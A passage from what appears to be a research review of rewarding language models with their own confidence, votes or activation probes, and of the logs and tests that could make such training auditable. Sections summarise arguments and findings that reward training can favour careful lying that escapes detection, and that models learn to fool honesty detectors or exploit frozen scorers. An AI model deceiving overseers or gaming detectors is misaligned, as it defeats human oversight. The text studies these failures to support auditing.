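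The equivalence also holds only for an update from a given set of weights. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions at each step, one with votes and one with the key, and the copy trained with the key ended up better. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the majority answer over 64 attempts on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with the key. The gap was smaller for single answers, whose accuracy improved by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with the key. In a comparison at step 10, doubling the number of questions per step didn't close the gap on the hardest problems.

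Voting did correct some mistakes on questions outside the training set. Of 66 difficult problems whose majority answer was initially wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, about three times as many as repeated sampling would produce by chance. This helps explain how Zuo and colleagues' model could become more accurate than its own initial majority vote.

The errors were slightly correlated from one step to the next. Between steps 3 and 11, their average cosine was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the answer-key gradients. They therefore accumulated slightly faster than pure noise would. This hardly matters over nine steps, but the most stable run in He et al. lasted about 1,000 steps, and nobody has measured the errors over a run that long.

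Votes saved from the starting model were almost as accurate as votes from the current model, but they produced much less of the update that the answer key would produce. A fixed list of votes would be easy to publish and check before training, but this evidence suggests that the model would learn less well from it.

### A bias shared by every question

If good signals can add up through shared weights, so can a common mistake. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) uses this to explain why collapse appears only with many questions.

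In Ding's simplest model, each question has two possible answers, plus and minus, and half the questions start out leaning each way. The logarithm of the odds on plus for question $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The number $u_i$ affects only that question. The number $v$ affects all of them, as a general preference for one answer would, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. With $N$ questions, majority voting changes the odds at an average rate of

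$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \eta\left[\frac{F(z_i)}{N} + \lambda^2 \langle F\rangle\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $F$ is the push that voting gives a question towards its leading answer, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all questions.

Each question's own push is divided by $N$, because training returns to each question less often when the set is larger, but the shared push isn't divided, because every question contributes to it. At the start, the shared push is close to zero because the questions leaning towards plus and minus cancel out. But random votes create a small imbalance, which grows while the questions are undecided. With three rollouts per question, a question is undecided while its leading answer has less than about 79% of the probability. Above that level, any further shared push has less and less effect.

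The result is a race. With few questions, each one settles on its own answer before the imbalance has grown much. With many, they stay undecided for longer, and the shared preference has time to overturn the answers of the questions leaning the other way. The critical number is

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the first random imbalance, $a$ is the starting log-odds of each question's leading answer, and $F^*$ is the push at the 79% boundary. A stronger shared influence lowers the critical number, and greater initial confidence raises it.

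Ding simulated the model with $\lambda = 0.1$, a leading answer that started at 62%, and 80% of leading answers correct. The critical number was about 536. Accuracy stayed near 80% well below that number, but above it the reward went to almost 1 and accuracy fell to 50% because every question received the same answer. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to less than a quarter of its value. No simulated run collapsed when every question began above the 79% boundary.

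### Removing the shared direction from a network

A real network has many ways to influence all its answers at once, so Ding tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Its task was to determine from six digits whether the first three added up to more than the last three. Ding first trained it briefly with correct answers, then with majority votes alone.

The ordinary network behaved as the model predicts, collapsing more often when there were more questions and when it started out less certain. Ding then built a version that processed each input twice, once with its two halves swapped, and subtracted one result from the other. A change that pushed every answer towards plus would cancel in the subtraction, and this version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared preference back, collapse returned, and nearly every run failed once that preference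 influenced answers about as strongly as each question influenced its own answer.

The experiment is good evidence for the cause because it removed one component and then restored it, but it is much weaker evidence for forecasting a particular run. Predictions based on the network before voting began ranked the risks fairly well but usually underestimated them. In one group of 42 runs, the theory gave almost no room for a shared bias to grow, yet 17 collapsed. Some of the errors arose because the influences between questions changed during training.

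Ding also tried a remedy: an extra reward for keeping the answers to different questions varied. If $\bar p$ is the average probability of plus across a batch, the extra term is

$$\beta H(\bar p),$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $\beta$ sets the weight. This leaves each question free to become certain while discouraging the same answer everywhere. In the simple model, any $\beta$ above one half prevented collapse and preserved accuracy.

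In the Transformer, the answers stayed evenly split between plus and minus, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network had learned some other pattern unrelated to the sums. An auditor who checked only for one repeated answer would have missed the failure.

Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, so the theory is still a proposed explanation for the failure at 512 questions. It is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' finding that the errors in the votes had almost no common direction, because they studied those votes early in training. A shared bias could start as a very small part of the update and grow later. Testing this would take a longer run with the same measurements.

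### Looking for what the errors share

An auditor needs to check whether the wrong rewards follow a pattern, as well as count them. Suppose two training logs each contain 20% wrong rewards. In one, the mistakes have unrelated causes, such as arithmetic slips and misread questions. In the other, nearly all of them favour short answers. The first run may still improve the model, while the second is likely to teach it to be brief whether or not brevity helps.

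An auditor can collect wrongly rewarded rollouts and compare them with correctly rewarded ones. Telling the two groups apart requires some correct answers from outside the model. Obvious features to compare are length, formatting, stock phrases, the final answer and the type of question. Ding's balanced but useless network shows that such a list will miss some patterns.

The same advice applies to external rewards. A unit test that rejects one unusual solution does limited damage, but a grader that scores confident prose higher makes the same error on every question. However, an auditor can examine an external grader separately, whereas a bias in the policy's own votes is mixed up with everything else the policy has learned.

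### When the model checks its own answers

He et al. found a more durable alternative on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 7 and 25 can reach 46 with 25 + 3 × 7. Finding such an expression can take many attempts, but checking one is quick.

In one experiment, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on 4,000 puzzles. In self-verification, the model wrote a solution and then, in response to a second prompt, judged whether it was correct. Both models did better with these judgements as the reward than with an entropy reward. Around step 200, reward accuracy dropped as the policy began to produce wrong answers that it judged correct. Reward accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of truly correct solutions kept rising.

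He et al. also count this as an external reward, although the model being trained gives the verdict and the result depended on how well it followed the checking instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with one checking prompt and failed with another. A version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%.

A checking prompt that makes the model too lenient would affect every puzzle, so it could create a shared error that large batches don't remove. But an outsider can test each verdict with a calculator, and a developer could avoid the problem by running the arithmetic directly. These experiments don't cover harder cases such as informal proofs, where checking may be easier than solving but no simple program can do the checking.

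### Confidence as a lost warning

People and software can use a model's uncertainty to decide when to check its work. For example, they can ask the same question eight times and send it to a person if the answers differ. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer to the handshake question, 15, 62.5% of the time and answers 12 otherwise. The eight answers will then differ about 98% of the time. If training on agreement raises the share of 15 to 97%, they will differ only about 22% of the time. The model is now wrong more often, and its mistake usually won't be sent to a person.

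In single-problem runs, He and colleagues had already shown that confidence in wrong answers can grow. Wilson and colleagues compared two runs across many questions. In the run trained on votes, average agreement exceeded accuracy by 9 percentage points at first and by 15 at the end. In the run trained on the answer key, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. Both runs used the same questions, so the type of reward probably caused the difference, though the comparison covers only one model and a short training run.

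External rewards can produce overconfidence too. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with rewards from an answer key and measured its confidence from token probabilities. On the 2024 AIME, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. To measure overconfidence, they grouped answers by confidence and added up the gaps in the groups where confidence exceeded accuracy, weighting each gap by the number of answers in the group.

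The model was badly overconfident before this training began, as the starting figure shows. The increase comes from rewarding correctness alone. If several lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, a model can get the full reward by putting all its probability on one of them, and it gains nothing by remaining uncertain. Ma and colleagues argue that this certainty then carries over to new questions, including ones the model gets wrong. So not all the overconfidence in a model trained with internal-state rewards should be attributed to those rewards. An audit would need the same model trained with an answer key for comparison.

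Developers who have an answer key can train confidence separately. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards for a model that states its confidence $c$ along with its answer. One reward is $1-(1-c)^2$ for a correct answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.36 when it states 60% and 0.20 when it states 100%. A reward for correctness alone doesn't penalize overstated confidence, and Tan and colleagues place it at the overconfident end of their range of rewards.

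Ma and colleagues reward the answer and the stated confidence separately, so that improving one doesn't interfere with the other. They train the confidence partly on the share of rollouts in the group that are correct. Across five mathematics tests, the method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.435 to 0.128, while accuracy was about the same as with ordinary GRPO.

Both methods require knowing which answers are right. If a developer used majority votes instead, the "share correct" would be the share of rollouts that agreed with the majority. For the handshake question, the model would learn to state a confidence of about 62% at the start of training and nearly 100% once all its rollouts gave the answer 15.

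## Rewards read from the model's activations

Confidence and agreement rewards come from a model's outputs and the probabilities behind them. A developer can also take the reward from the activations that precede those probabilities. The usual tool is a probe, the kind of small classifier used in contrast-consistent search. For a hidden state $h$, a simple probe gives the probability

$$g(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b).$$

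Researchers usually fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled examples, such as statements marked true or false, whereas contrast-consistent search uses no labels. The probe can then score any new text the model processes, and training can use that score as a reward.

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire used probes in this way to reduce hallucinations, which are unsupported claims that a model presents as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion weights.

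### From web searches to a reward

The team first had Gemma write detailed answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. A larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed about 65 checkable claims per answer, including names, dates and citations. Gemini then checked every claim twice by web search, and the team kept a label only if both checks agreed. Of nearly 5 million claims, 65.5% had support, 22.9% didn't, and the rest were undecided.

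Gemma maintained, corrected or retracted each unsupported claim in a short continuation of the answer. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions, again with web search. Only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69.4% of the retractions withdrew the right part of the claim.

Prasad and colleagues fitted four probes to these labels. One finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that a claim is unsupported. This second probe gives a random unsupported claim a higher probability than a random supported one about 94% of the time. The last two estimate whether a correction or a retraction succeeded. The team also checked whether the probes were calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 70% should happen about 70% of the time. The probes did well, but they were compared with Gemini's labels, which can be wrong. The researchers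 checked more than 500 random examples by hand but report no error rate.

During training, the probes flagged any claim with at least a 70% chance of being unsupported, and Gemma wrote 32 attempts at dealing with it. A correction earned roughly the correction probe's probability of success. For a retraction with a probability of success $p$, the reward was

$$r = 0.65 \times \operatorname{clip}(p - \lambda,\ 0.1,\ 0.95),$$

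where "clip" raises lower values to 0.1 and cuts higher ones to 0.95. The number $\lambda$ rose whenever retractions made up more than 40% of the attempts and fell when they made up less. It was there because retracting is easier than correcting. After 60 steps, the model properly retracted about half of the false claims that the probes caught and fixed under 3% of them. By step 360, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

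The original Gemma also graded the text of each attempt. Illegible attempts earned −0.2, and those that were vague or maintained the claim earned 0.

### What the 58% reduction includes

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 new questions. Based on averages over three runs, most of that reduction depends on running the probes while the model is in use. The software flags a claim, the model writes 32 possible corrections or retractions, and the software inserts the best one before the model continues.

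| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| With corrections and retractions inserted | 9.6 | 35% |
| After subtracting the errors they resolve and adding the ones they cause | 7.4 | 13% |

The largest part of the reduction comes from inserting corrections early enough to affect the rest of the answer. With a single attempt per flagged claim, the paper's results imply a reduction of about 31% for the original model, without any added training, and 57% for the trained one. Training directly on the labelled corrections and retractions, without reinforcement learning, gave a 39% reduction in the one run tested.

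The trained model didn't improve by claiming less. On its own it made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, and Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time. But inserted text derailed about 3% of answers. In one, the model retracted its claim that a real court case existed, then kept alternating between discussing the case and denying any knowledge of it.

The main limitation is that Gemini also graded the final test, using the same instructions and tools that produced the training labels. If Gemini wrongly rejects a certain kind of claim, the probes learn the mistake, the reward reinforces it, and the mistake can raise the test score.

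Probe rewards save less money once the cost of labels is included. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818. Having Gemini grade the same 9.8 million attempts would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone, or about 90 times as much. Goodfire's web article *Features as Rewards*, which has the same title as the paper, gives a lower figure of roughly $2,500 for training over about 360 steps. Neither probe figure includes the labels. At the paper's price of $35 per thousand searches, the labels cost roughly $58,000, which covers checking every claim twice in batches of ten and grading about 660,000 corrections and retractions. With the labels included, grading with Gemini would cost five to six times as much as using probe rewards for a single run of this length, although a developer can reuse the labels in later runs.

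### Where the signal is read and where its standard comes from

Calling this reward "internal" conflates whose activations the probe reads with what determined which activations should score highly. Prasad and colleagues read the reward from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the policy's text. The standard for a high score came mostly from Gemini's web searches.

| Reward | Read from | Source of the standard |
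|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | A separate network | People's or another model's choices |
| Goodfire's probes | Activations of a frozen copy | Gemini's labels |
| The same probes with a live reader | Activations of the policy | Gemini's labels |
| Self-certainty | The policy's token probabilities | The policy |

Goodfire's design is much closer to a learned reward model than to self-certainty. Like a reward model, it adds a small component to an existing network and fits it to outside labels. Developers usually adjust the whole reward model to fit the labels, while Prasad and colleagues adjusted only the probes. An overseer who hears that a reward "comes from the model's activations" therefore can't tell whether anyone outside the model set the standard.

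Goodfire explains that the frozen copy lets the policy raise its reward only through the words it writes, not by changing the activations that the probe reads. Zhao and colleagues' policy still quickly learned to exploit a frozen copy that scored confidence. Prasad and colleagues saw no comparable exploitation in 360 steps. Their external labels or the extra checks on legibility and content may explain the difference, but no experiment has separated the two.

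Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, used a frozen reader with a different outside standard to train models to stop reasoning once they had enough to answer. To label examples, they cut off a model's reasoning after each step, asked for an answer and checked it with an answer key or test program. They counted any steps after the first correct answer as padding. They trained a probe to recognise padding from a frozen model's activations, then withheld the reward from correct rollouts with too much padding.

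On a programming test, the probe detected padding in 26.7% of rollouts after ordinary training and 7.6% after training with the filter. Because the probe had also shaped the reward, Parekh and Goyal asked GPT-4.1 to judge rollouts without seeing the probe scores, which gives better evidence than reusing the training grader. GPT-4.1 rated 49% of the ordinary rollouts and 73% of the filtered ones as free of padding. Final accuracy on 131 problems was slightly lower with the filter (18.3%) than without it (21.4%).

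Parekh and Goyal also say that Goodfire's probes read the policy as it changes during training, but Goodfire's paper says the probes read the base model. An auditor who relied on Parekh and Goyal's description would ask for hundreds of checkpoints when only the base model is needed.

### The five properties with a frozen or live reader

| Property | Frozen reader | Live reader |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Rule and labels, but not the probe's weights | The same |
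| Recomputable | With one saved model and a short log | Only with the checkpoint that scored each rollout |
| Independent | Mostly | Mostly, but the labels describe the original model's text |
| Disputable | Yes | Yes, but error rates can change during the run |
| Stable | The probe's score, but not Goodfire's full reward | No |

Goodfire's rule had a fault that a person could have predicted by reading it before training. Maintaining a flagged claim earned 0, while a retraction that passed the other checks earned at least 0.065, so the rule rewarded the model for abandoning a flagged claim even when it was true. In tests, about one flagged claim in seven was supported. The original model had maintained between 29% and 44% of these, and the trained model maintained almost none. The 58% figure counts each correct claim spoiled this way as an error, but the model still spoils about one per answer.

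The same rule limits stability, because the policy's reward can change even when a frozen reader gives the same probe score. If the retraction probe gives a probability of 0.8, the reward is 0.52 when $\lambda$ is 0 and about 0.33 when $\lambda$ is 0.3. To recompute the reward, an auditor needs the value of $\lambda$ at each step, which takes almost no storage to log. The log should also include the original Gemma's judgements of legibility and content, because the software sampled them at random and a second run might give different verdicts.

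Outsiders can dispute individual scores because the model's claims are about the world. Goodfire provides a public viewer with selected answers from before and after training, and the paper prints Gemini's reasons for its verdicts on random examples. In one, the model had claimed that European regulators blocked a deal between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, but they blocked it in 2019. The trained model wrote that it wasn't aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005, and Gemini accepted this as a correct retraction. A reader could reasonably object that the retraction obscures the fact that regulators did block the deal, though in a different year.

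With a live reader, the scores can change even when the labels and the probe stay the same. For example, *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which used probes only for measurement, describes a probe fitted to a starting model to separate problems whose answer the model could derive from those it couldn't. In ten training runs, the unchanged probe still gave derivable problems higher scores on the trained model's activations, averaging +22 to +27, against +2 to +13 for the others. But any score above zero meant "derivable", so the original cutoff no longer separated the two groups.

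GRPO would normally cancel a shift shared by a whole group, but the shift still matters when a rule has fixed limits, such as Goodfire's 70% threshold for flagging claims. If every correction scored above the 0.95 limit, all of them would get the same reward.

Goodfire's own check had a more favourable result. Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 attempts, reading activations first from the original model and then from the trained one. The chosen attempts properly fixed or retracted about 55% of the detected errors in both cases, so the probes' ranking was still about as useful after training against a frozen reader. The check didn't test training in which the policy's own activations determined its reward throughout.

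### The case for looking beyond behaviour

Prasad and colleagues argue that activations can contain information that a model fails to use when asked. They had the original Gemma write 256 attempts for each detected error, then chose one using either the probes or Gemma's own written scores. Attempts chosen with the probes succeeded about 34% of the time and those chosen with Gemma's scores about 22%, compared with 17% for a single attempt. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written scores made the model hallucinate more.

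Byrnes (2025) argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that a reward based only on outward behaviour can punish only the lies that someone notices. Suppose a lie earns +1 if it succeeds and −1 if an overseer catches it. If overseers catch 90% of careless lies and 20% of careful ones, careless lies earn −0.8 on average and careful ones +0.6. Training then favours careful lying, even though the overseers never reward a lie they recognise.

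Byrnes doubts that an obvious remedy, punishing a model when it falls for staged temptations, would change its goals. He compares the model to a prisoner who is caught escaping several times and learns to choose a better moment. He also does not think that a classifier trained on many labelled examples would solve the problem, because a system that can fool people can fool the classifier too.

Byrnes's later essay *Reward Function Design* uses human compassion as a contrast. Most people would refuse to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens for a trivial gift, even if nobody could find out, because the thought itself is unpleasant. He suggests that rewards for AI could also respond to thoughts, which would require a way to read them.

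Byrnes's argument is mainly about future systems that learn more like human brains do. He extends it to language models only if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning. He concedes that the basic argument isn't conclusive, since training doesn't always find the strategy with the highest reward. He also hasn't worked out in detail how rewards that respond to thoughts would avoid the problem.

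His argument doesn't support Goodfire's design as much as it might seem to. Let $h_\phi(x,y)$ be the frozen model's activations when it processes prompt $x$ and rollout $y$, and $h_{\theta_k}(x,y)$ those of the policy at step $k$. The two kinds of probe score are

$$r_{\text{frozen}} = g(h_\phi(x,y)), \qquad r_{\text{live}} = g(h_{\theta_k}(x,y)).$$

The frozen score depends only on the text, so an honest policy and a deceptive one that wrote the same words would receive the same score. By Byrnes's definition, this is still a reward for outward behaviour. Only a live reader could give them different scores, but those scores are harder to recompute and can drift.

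*The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that, in experiments on a programming task, training against a detector can teach a model to satisfy the detector without becoming honest. This is the argument against using either reader as a reward, but it doesn't rule out such rewards, because some training settings in the same experiments reliably produced honest models. Prasad and colleagues think the intended behaviour was easier for their model to learn than evading the probes, but they accept that longer training could change that.

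## Records and tests that could make such training auditable

A developer who rewards a model for confidence or agreement can keep records that let someone else recompute the rewards, and run tests that show when those rewards go wrong. We put together the log and tests proposed here, but researchers have already built many of the parts for other purposes.

### A log for one training step

Suppose the handshake question comes up at step 400 of a majority-vote run, and five of the eight rollouts end in the wrong answer, 15. The log for that question would have six items.

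| Item | What an auditor can do with it | What it can't provide |
|---|---|---|
| Question identifier and the rule that selected it | Find the question and repeat the selection | A correct answer |
| All eight rollouts, as token numbers | Recount the vote | A standard independent of the model |
| The reward for each rollout | Compare it with a recomputed score | Evidence that the rollout deserved it |
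| Fingerprint of the reward code | Confirm which rule ran, and read it | A list of the answers the rule favours |
| Fingerprint of the checkpoint | Identify the weights needed to recompute a confidence reward | Scores that stay the same between steps |
| Sampling settings, random seed, software and processor | Rescore the rollouts under the same conditions | Freedom from rounding differences |

An auditor can read the objective in the reward code and recompute it with the rollouts, settings and saved checkpoint. The log records the training step for every score, but it can't make the objective stable or independent. It helps with disputes only if someone has a correct answer to compare with the rewards. The developer should also keep rollouts that were counted in the vote but not used in the update, and questions that a filter removed.

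A fingerprint here is a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that used several of these items. The organisers trained a model with 32 billion weights using rollouts from computers that anyone could volunteer. Each computer hashed the checkpoint it had downloaded and compared the result with the organisers' hash. A seed, the starting number for a random draw, determined which questions each computer received, and the organisers repeated the draw to catch anyone who had picked easy ones. They also rejected rewards outside set limits, although a false reward within the limits would pass.

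The servers that distributed the weights kept only the last five checkpoints. A hash can confirm that a saved checkpoint is the right one, but nobody can rebuild the weights from the hash, so the developer has to keep the checkpoint files too.

### A reference set kept from the training team

A reference set is a set of labelled questions kept out of training. At fixed intervals, the auditor has the current checkpoint answer them and plots its accuracy beside the average reward. If the reward rises while accuracy falls, the auditor has reason to stop the run and investigate.

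The size of the set determines how small a change the auditor can detect. If the model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 50% accuracy, a test with 400 questions has a margin of error of ±4.9 percentage points. With 100 questions the margin is ±9.8 points, and reducing it to ±2 points requires about 2,400 questions.

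Using the same questions each time makes comparisons more precise. Suppose that between two checks the model goes from right to wrong on 40 of the 400 questions and from wrong to right on 20. Its accuracy has fallen by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±3.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 400 new questions at each check, the margin would be about ±6.9, and chance could easily explain the same fall. Frequent checks also make a false alarm more likely, so the auditor should decide in advance how large a drop will trigger a review.

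These checks take little extra compute. A 1,000-step run with 32 questions per step and eight rollouts per question produces 256,000 rollouts. Checking 400 questions every 50 steps adds 8,000, or about 3%. The interval should depend on the number of weight updates, because a run by He and colleagues with 64 updates per step collapsed within 20 steps, before the first check at step 50.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own metrics and protect them against gaming. A training team that sees the reference scores can choose settings, or a stopping point, that happen to suit those 400 questions. When the reward is a majority vote, the team can also train on the questions without the answers, as Zuo and colleagues did. The auditor should therefore keep both the questions and the answers off the training team's machines, or replace any questions the team has seen.

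The auditor can also apply the run's own reward to the reference answers to measure the reward's accuracy and check whether its errors share a pattern, such as a preference for short answers. Errors that share a pattern do more damage than scattered ones.

### Whether the labels belong in training, and whether they exist

A developer with correct answers to 400 of a run's 17,000 questions probably loses little by holding those labels back from training, since they cover only about 2% of the questions. Training on them would remove the evidence about the other 98%. The case for holding labels back is weaker when a developer has only 100, since they give a wide margin of error and might help more as training data. One compromise is to hold them back during the unlabelled training and train on them afterwards. Zhao and colleagues got good results by using self-certainty first and the answer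 key second. Checking that final stage would require new labels.

An auditor may have no labels to hold back on tasks beyond human competence, but people can still check the answers to some difficult questions. An auditor can differentiate a complicated function and ask the model to recover the original. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a computer can verify in seconds, as He and colleagues point out. In science, an auditor could ask the model to predict experimental results that will arrive during the run.

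Checkable questions may differ from the ones that motivated the internal-state reward. A model could stay excellent at integrals while becoming more confident in a false medical theory. Canavan and colleagues found that labels from easier tasks improved unsupervised methods only in some cases, so auditors have little reason to assume that accuracy on checkable questions carries over to the rest. A drop in that accuracy is evidence that something is wrong, but an auditor who sees no drop still knows little about the questions nobody can check.

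### Answers saved before training

Overall accuracy can stay about the same even when training makes many wrong answers right and many right answers wrong. The developer should therefore save the starting model's answers to every question, or to a large random sample, before training and compare them with the trained model's answers.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, compared models' accuracy on each problem before and after majority-vote training. Across three models and two sets of mathematics problems, 44.5% of problems were reliably right both before and after training. The models went from wrong to right on 0.7% of problems and became less accurate on 21.6%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from wrong to right on 0.2% of MATH-500 problems and became less accurate on 53.8%, yet its overall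 score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

The Llama figures are inconsistent. Lin and colleagues report an average accuracy drop of 63 percentage points on the problems that got worse. If those were 53.8% of the total, they alone would lower the overall score by 34 points, and the only group that improved on average was far too small to offset this. Elsewhere, the paper gives the share that got worse as over 60%. Either share is hard to reconcile with *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, where the same model still solved about 90% of the problems it had initially solved. The amount of hidden damage is therefore uncertain, but comparing individual questions is the right way to measure it.

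Without labels, the comparison shows which answers changed but not which changes were improvements. It still saves reviewers work. If the leading answer changes on 750 of 7,500 questions, they can start with those 750. Checking only those would miss questions that the model got wrong from the start and only became more certain about.

### One answer or format across unrelated questions

An auditor can detect some failures without labels. Suppose the auditor keeps 500 unrelated problems with numerical answers, and the model's most common answer appears 15 times before training and 90 times at step 300. Unrelated problems shouldn't start to share an answer, so the auditor has good reason to think one answer is spreading.

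The same check works for opening phrases, closing phrases and answer lengths. File compression gives a rough measure of overall similarity, because repetitive text compresses to a smaller size. If 1,000 rollouts compress to half the size of an earlier 1,000 with the same total length, the rollouts have become more alike.

Similarity isn't always a fault, because training with an answer key also teaches a model to present its answers in a standard form. A short answer-key run therefore makes a useful comparison. He et al. found that average token entropy fell faster in training with majority votes than in training with an answer key. A check like this would also have missed the failure of Ding's small network.

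### Votes that stop changing

Lin and colleagues propose an early warning based on how often the majority answer changes. For question $i$ at step $t$, the flip rate over the last $W$ steps is

$$\mathrm{FR}_i^t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t}\mathbf{1}\left[a^*_{i,s} \neq a^*_{i,s-1}\right],$$

where $a^*_{i,s}$ is the majority answer at step $s$. If the handshake vote changes its winner in three of the last ten steps, the flip rate is 0.3. An auditor can calculate this from the logged answers at almost no cost.

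The flip rate tended to rise early in training and then collapse as the model settled on one answer. Lin and colleagues call the early period the "correct-answer extinction window" because it is the last time a correct answer still gets some votes on questions the model will end up getting wrong. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer got about 58% of the votes on such questions at the start and almost none by the final third of training. The window lasted roughly the first third of the run and was shorter on the harder AIME problems.

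TTRL-Guard is a modified training method that uses the flip rate. While a question's votes are changing, it reduces the reward and gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. If the votes have changed often but now strongly favour one answer, it sometimes skips the question.

| Model | Average accuracy with ordinary voting | With TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1% | 29.2% |
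| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6% | 59.7% |

Qwen2.5 had its largest relative gain on the 2025 AIME, where its score rose from 15.6% to 24.1%. The test has 30 problems, so the gain is between two and three more correct answers.

A falling flip rate can't show whether the model has settled on a right or wrong answer, and it can't reveal questions on which the model was confidently wrong from the start. Lin and colleagues say that their method works best when initial accuracy is between 30% and 70%, and that its settings need adjusting for each dataset. The measure also requires repeated votes on the same questions, so in a run that passes through 17,000 questions once, an auditor would have to sample a fixed group of questions repeatedly.

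The paper's abstract and main formula conflict, which is another reason to log the reward code. The abstract describes the method as reducing rewards when the flip rate declines, but the formula reduces them when the flip rate is high.

### Collapsing a copy on purpose

He et al. suggest a test to run before the main training. The developer trains a copy of the model with majority votes as the reward and records the Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that took longer to collapse generally gained more from ordinary answer-key training. The collapse step predicted these gains better than a comparison of each model's success in one attempt with its success in 256.

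Updating after every question made the models collapse sooner but did not greatly change their order. The seven runs collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, for a total of 662 steps. He and colleagues estimate that these runs used 1.19 billion tokens, while training all seven models with an answer key used 6.66 billion, or 5.6 times as many. That estimate assumes 32 questions per step. With 64, the paper's usual setting, the ratio would be about 2.8.

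An early collapse would be a reason not to train that model on its own votes for long. But seven models are a small sample, and the step count from a deliberately harsh run doesn't show how long a normal run can safely last. The test also can't replace monitoring, because a run is already badly damaged by the time fewer than 1% of its rewards are right.

He and colleagues measure reward accuracy against an answer key, so a developer needs correct answers to at least a sample of the questions, even though they say the test requires none.

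### Rescoring with a frozen copy

When a confidence reward rises, either the model is writing different text or it is scoring similar text more highly. An auditor can separate these effects with a frozen copy of the starting model. Let $s_k(y_k)$ be the average score of the rollouts from step $k$, using the weights from step $k$, and let $s_0$ be the score from the frozen copy. Then

$$s_k(y_k)-s_0(y_0) = \underbrace{[s_k(y_k)-s_0(y_k)]}_{\text{change in the scorer}} + \underbrace{[s_0(y_k)-s_0(y_0)]}_{\text{change in the text}}.$$

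Suppose the average entropy reward rises from −0.50 to −0.20 by step 400, and the frozen copy scores the new rollouts at −0.45. Then 0.05 of the increase comes from the text and 0.25 from the changed weights. If the frozen copy scored the rollouts at −0.22 instead, 0.28 of the increase would come from the text, and the auditor should read the rollouts for repetition.

The test requires one saved checkpoint and one pass over each sampled rollout. He et al. used a similar measurement to track how far a policy had moved from its starting point. After 600 steps on 32 questions, the average log-probability of the policy's rollouts was only 0.057 higher under its own weights than under the starting weights.

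The frozen copy has the same misconceptions as the starting model, so a high score from it isn't evidence that an answer is right. The developer must also keep the copy out of the reward, because the policy could learn to exploit it there.

### Committing to the log before an inspection

These tests assume that the log is genuine, but a developer could rewrite it after learning which steps an auditor wants to see. To make such changes detectable, the developer can give the auditor a hash of each log entry as soon as the step ends. An entry that is changed later will no longer match its hash. A matching hash doesn't show that the entry was true when it was recorded.

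A Merkle tree repeatedly combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. With 1,000 entries, an auditor needs only about ten other hashes to check one entry against the root. The 2020 paper *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* uses hashes in this way so that a developer has to reveal only the data behind the checkpoints being inspected.

The system in *SciCheck* (2026) uses a single root to commit to all the checkpoints from one pass through the data, then keeps only those needed for randomly chosen checks. This would save the most storage with large models. As in the search for grading errors, random checks are likely to miss rare problems. If 5% of the steps are false, 60 checks will find at least one of them about 95% of the time, but if only one step in 1,000 is false, that falls to about 6%.

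### Activation fingerprints

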